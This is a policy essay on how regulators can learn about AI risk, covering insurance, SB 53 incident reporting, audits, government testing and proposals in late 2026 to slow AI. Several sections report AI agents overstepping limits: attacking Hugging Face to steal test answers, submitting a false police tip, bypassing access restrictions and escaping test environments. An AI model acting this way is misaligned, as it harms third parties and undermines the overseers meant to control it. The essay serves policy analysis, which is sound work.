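Risk-based insurance worked for underground fuel tanks in Michigan. The state used to pay for cleaning up leaks, and owners of old tanks paid no more than anyone else. When the state stopped paying, owners had to buy private insurance, which was more expensive for leak-prone tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, because owners replaced or closed their worst tanks.

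Insurers could price coverage for tanks because tanks leak often. Insurers need about 100 claims to estimate a claim rate to within 20%, and there haven't been 100 AI catastrophes to study. Rapid capability progress makes the problem worse because past claims involve older, less capable models. In late 2025, several insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

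Nuclear power had the same difficulty. In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, so Congress added up to $500 million of government cover. Today reactor operators would share the cost of a large accident at any American plant, so each has a reason to watch the others. A similar pool for AI companies could work without accurate premiums, but a legislature would have to make membership compulsory. Small developers could reasonably object to sharing the cost of a much larger company's mistakes.

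### Incident reporting

Incident reports can reach a regulator long before a lawsuit or an insurance claim does, if the duty to report covers the right events. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harms.

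California's reporting deadlines matter less than its definition of an incident. In 2026, OpenAI told its AI agents to hack as part of a cybersecurity test. The local news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. In August, a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

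The legal research group LawAI explains why. Three of SB 53's four incident categories did not apply. One of those three covers catastrophic harm, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and LawAI doubts that the attack qualified. When the threshold for reporting is this high, regulators will get little evidence until the disaster the law is meant to prevent has happened.

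Aviation dealt with outdated rules by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and controllers can report mistakes, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system works partly because NASA can't punish anyone. AI has no such body, although OpenAI, which once opposed California's AI safety law, SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after a hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

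Outsiders know little about what companies have reported under SB 53. The state publishes no individual reports, and its first annual summary is due in 2027. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies' own announcements.

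#### How long a signal takes

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page belonging to the Philadelphia police, Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

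Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of misbehaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, withheld the organisations' names at their request and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

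A more serious incident took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test that its developers wrongly believed was cut off from the internet. Anthropic found the incident only in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a July search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar cases but missed a set of transcripts. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as severe.

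A shorter legal deadline would have done little to reduce the seven-month delay, because SB 53's deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, and most of the delay came before that. Regulators would learn sooner if they required companies to keep complete logs and search them regularly. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can do has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it nearly doubled in the 81 days before the Philadelphia police heard about a form. Officials who waited for such reports would be reading about models that newer ones had already overtaken.

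### Duties on the company

A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, but a company that spends billions on AI is still easy to identify a year later. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the lawyer Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever models they build. SB 53 partly takes this approach, since its duties to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers carry over from one model to the next, and its strictest duties depend partly on revenue.

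The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts too.

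The weak part of SB 53 is checking whether companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing. A badly done assessment would be much harder for outsiders to spot than a missing one.

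The attorney general can demand more. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October the office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about its security after the Hugging Face attack. This power is useful, but the state used it only after a break-in.

Company-level duties also don't cover small developers. If the computation needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $10 million in about two and a half years, even if chips get no cheaper. Rules for large companies could therefore give regulators a few years' warning of what smaller ones will be able to build.

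### Independent auditors

According to a California Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits after giving the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. A year later, the companies voluntarily accepted outside auditors.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Six companies signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Their commitments include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

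The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire the auditors up to a month before setting the standards that the auditors are presumably meant to check.

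Who pays the auditor may matter more than how current the rules are. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

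Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors. An AI audit also requires far more judgement than measuring smoke, so a second auditor could not easily prove the first one wrong. Even so, preparing for outside review can uncover problems. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing the January break-in while assembling records to share with METR.

### Government tests and hidden systems

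A government that tests models itself doesn't need to trust a company's account or its choice of auditor. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute gave the model internet access, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's standard cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

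The 43 runs put the true rate under those conditions between about 11% and 35%. The institute published its findings in August, more than two months before Anthropic's own assessment, so public testers can produce evidence of their own. They can also cause harm, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Good testing needs skilled staff, secure computers and access to models with their safeguards off. Companies have reason to guard those models closely because a thief would want them too.

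Most government testing has looked at models that are about to go on sale, but the most capable systems exist inside companies first. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the American and British institutes had no way to track or assess systems that a company used only internally. The attack on Hugging Face and the false tip in Philadelphia both began with a developer's own use of its models, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed them.

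*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that most could be read to cover companies' internal use of AI, because "deploy" need not mean "release to the public". It recommends that companies tell selected government agencies about an internal system's capabilities and safety measures before using it. Governments already regulate dangerous pathogens and new chemicals in the laboratory, well before anyone sells a product.

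SB 53 contains a modest version of this duty. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, though they may specify another reasonable schedule. The state has no routine way to test the systems itself.

Clymer and colleagues want companies to tell their governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. They also suggest that officials interview technical staff, which takes few resources and needs no new test. They warn that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 131 days, it grows almost 50-fold in two years, so a government that waits for clear signs of danger will probably start too late. Companies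 fear that disclosure will help their rivals. Anthropic gave that reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

### Reducing harm whatever the rule says

Two defences worked in 2026 without relying on AI law or on knowing that an AI was responsible. A spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching detectives. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

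Prompt software updates, or patches, work the same way. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. British auditors found that every infected health service organisation was running unpatched or unsupported software. A working patch existed for most of the infected computers, so faster patching could have prevented much of the damage.

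This defence weakens as attackers get faster. Suppose half the remaining vulnerable computers are patched every 30 days. After 59 days, about a quarter are still open to attack. If half are patched every ten days instead, only 2% are. If AI lets attackers build a working attack in ten days, those shares rise to 79% and 50%. Defenders would then have to use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers learn of them.

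Hospitals and power companies are wary of instant updates because a bad one can shut them down. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Organisations that want to patch quickly need spare systems to test updates on and staff who can undo a bad one.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can likewise screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. But in 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work, though the team had to find the weakness and distribute the fix before anyone exploited it.

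## Should AI be slowed down so that regulators can learn?

Better-designed rules, courts and auditors can help regulators keep up with AI. The other option is to slow AI down. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI may become before safeguards catch up, and Anthropic responded in early December with measurements of its own models.

Whether slowing AI helps regulators learn depends on whether policies slow the development of new capabilities or only their release. Officials learned quickly about the COVID-19 vaccines partly because millions of people received a product that stayed the same. Policies that hold back new capabilities while people keep using current models come closest to those conditions. Policies that only delay release create nearly the opposite conditions, since a company can keep improving a model that few outsiders have seen.

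### Five ways to slow down

| Policy | What it slows | Who would supply the evidence | What regulators could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Deployment | Early users and outside researchers | Common faults and misuse |
| Waiting period before launch | Deployment | Government testers | Dangerous abilities they know to test for |
| Delay before internal use | AI-assisted research | Company staff and outside evaluators | How a model behaves inside the company |
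| Cap on capability or research computing | Capability progress | Users of current models, company records | Slow harms of models already in use |
| Pause | Capability progress, for a set time | The same people, and anyone building new tests | The same, if someone is looking |

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would misuse. It published a small version in February and three larger ones by November. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell found that readers judged the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the second-largest's, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry misplaced in retrospect, but says it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", in which society gets to know each level of capability before the next one arrives. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI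 breakthrough theory* says that learning from products in use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Iterative deployment favors releasing models early and in small steps, so it may not slow AI development.

Slowing AI down so that regulators can learn works best if capabilities improve without large jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, assumes that progress will be roughly continuous as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow, though not necessarily over calendar time, because AI that speeds up research could make the inputs grow much faster. Suppose that each tenfold increase in inputs brings a new level of capability, and that testing a level takes six months. Progress is equally smooth in DeepMind's sense whether inputs grow tenfold in a year or in two months. But testers finish six months before the next level arrives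 if the increase takes a year, while three more levels will have arrived by the time they finish testing the first if it takes two months.

Tests in the early stages can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after launching it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A regulator who had seen only those results would probably have approved it.

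A waiting period before launch would give government testers a few weeks with a finished model, as President Trump's June 2026 order envisaged. In that time, they could find out whether the model can break into a simulated network, but not how it affects schools. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 17% in 30 days, so a wait of that length would delay progress only slightly.

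Even before releasing a model, a company could use it to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to wait after finishing a new model before using it internally to develop stronger AI, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which also include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. During the delay, the evaluators could study how the model behaves in the company's own systems, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

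A cap could instead limit the share of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. In one example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log each job's computing time, user, model and data, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat on a basic version of this scheme, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

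Companies would also have a reason to relabel their research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They exempt serving customers from the limit, partly because giving people outside the company access to models spreads information about what the models can do. Limiting capabilities research but not customer use is probably the most attractive of the five policies for regulatory learning, because people keep using the models and the logs are evidence.

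### The pause that did not happen

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The institute proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched an AI company that July.

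Governments learned a good deal without a pause. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test AI models in early November 2023. A six-month pause would have ended in late September, before either institute existed. The letter's supporters could reply that a pause would have pushed governments to act sooner, though ChatGPT's rapid spread was what first got their attention.

Use also corrected some of the letter's fears and exposed problems it had not mentioned, such as chatbots that flatter their users. The letter warned of a flood of propaganda, but Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Joshua Gans's work, concludes that a pause is useful only if people can learn about the harms during it.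 People mostly could not have learned about the harms of misinformation and flattery during a pause.

The letter's case for a pause was stronger for dangerous abilities, since researchers can test for those without millions of users. But good tests take a long time to build. METR published its time-horizon measure in March 2025, two years after the letter, so a six-month pause would probably have been too short. Slower progress would still have helped, because the test would have stayed useful for longer.

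### The exchange of late 2026

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026). That month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

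On 22 November Pachocki suggested a yardstick for a common limit. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ to the $N$ pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction scores 1. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's published scores start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and drop below 0.8 for the latest models. These scores must be losses, because perplexity can't be below 1.

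Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the essay does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that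 broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems fair to the essay as written but less fair to the underlying idea, since a regulator could supply the missing details.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes Pachocki's openness and offers to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

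The first is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

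Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reads OpenAI's chart the same way. The chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over roughly that period, the longest time horizon METR measured grew about 90-fold. Capping loss at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the other progress. The chart may be misleading, though, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during those years and tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

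Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the measure. A developer could train a model to have a worse loss without making it less capable, for example by using less of the kind of text that the test contains. Differences in data and in how models split text already make losses hard to compare across companies.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

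The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests, because Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the actual dangers but are harder to measure. METR's time-horizon test stopped measuring the best models reliably, and Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's study of its research. Lorica notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. A regulator would do best to track loss as one long-running series rather than use it as the limit itself.

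Regulators have already learned something from the exchange, because each company published figures it had kept secret. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable anywhere. Most of the 2026 models would also fall below the same threshold in California's frontier AI law, if the state counts computation as Anthropic does.

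### What slowing would cost

Altman and Brockman argue that AI already speeds up science, helps find treatments and strengthens cyber defence, and that it is "imperative" to keep building smarter systems. If the next generation of models would be worth $1 trillion a year, a six-month delay would cost about $500 billion. That would be worthwhile if the delay made a $50 trillion catastrophe at least one percentage point less likely. The cost would be higher if every later generation also came six months late. It would be lower if the delay applied only to the strongest models, because people would keep the benefits of current ones, which get cheaper every year.

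Gans argues that some harms show up only in use, which counts against staged release and waiting periods. His argument hardly applies to a cap on new capabilities, since hundreds of millions of people would still be using current models. But under a cap, regulators could not observe harms that only the next generation would cause.

### Rivals who keep going

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They also suggested that major developers could agree on a maximum yearly rate of capability growth, backed by a new international organisation. Altman and Brockman's 2026 proposal revives this idea without the organisation.

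Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on the pace of AI development. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. According to China's account of Trump's November talks with President Xi Jinping, AI should always remain under human control, a principle that does not limit speed. The two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help regulators in both countries learn from each other's accidents, even if neither country slows down.

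According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. But if American companies were six months ahead and halved their pace, Chinese companies moving at full speed would catch up in a year, or sooner if they could copy published methods. A cap that only American companies obey therefore has to be short or mild, unless the chip controls work.

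### Antitrust law

American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

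Companies that agree to slow down could break antitrust law even if their motives are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A company can still slow down on its own, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that laboratories could adopt individually. But courts can infer an agreement from public signals followed by similar conduct, so it would be risky for companies to announce the same limit at the same time.

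A statute would solve the problem more cleanly, since each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Short of that, the Defense Production Act already lets competitors cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in 2020. Officials attend meetings held under these agreements, so they would hear the companies' safety evidence directly. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but it is a weak basis for a common limit on capability.

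### When the extra time would be useful

Regulators can waste extra time. Robotaxi fleets stayed tiny for years, and NHTSA still has no driving test for them. The 1974 pause in genetic engineering went better because the NIH had a committee to write guidelines, which it finished within two years. An agency therefore needs staff, legal access to AI systems and a list of questions before AI slows down. The European Commission has a small evaluation unit and would have to hire more evaluators before a slowdown.

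The slowdown should also apply to the models that companies use internally, since delaying only public launches would let AI-assisted research continue at full speed. It should keep current models on sale, so that slow harms have time to appear in a product that is not constantly changing. It should also start early, because a technology's harms may become harder to reduce as the technology grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume this in the case where waiting also gives people time to reduce those harms.

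The end of the slowdown matters as much as its start. If a pause ends on a fixed date, a company can wait it out and learn nothing. Pachocki's limits would end only when developers could understand and monitor their models well enough, which gives companies a reason to pay for better monitoring. But someone other than the companies has to decide when they have met that condition. An outside team could plant 200 examples of misbehaviour in a model's work and count how many the company's monitors caught. If the monitors caught 190, they would probably detect more than 90% of misbehaviour of that kind. The team would have to write new examples for each model, because a company could train its monitors on the old ones.
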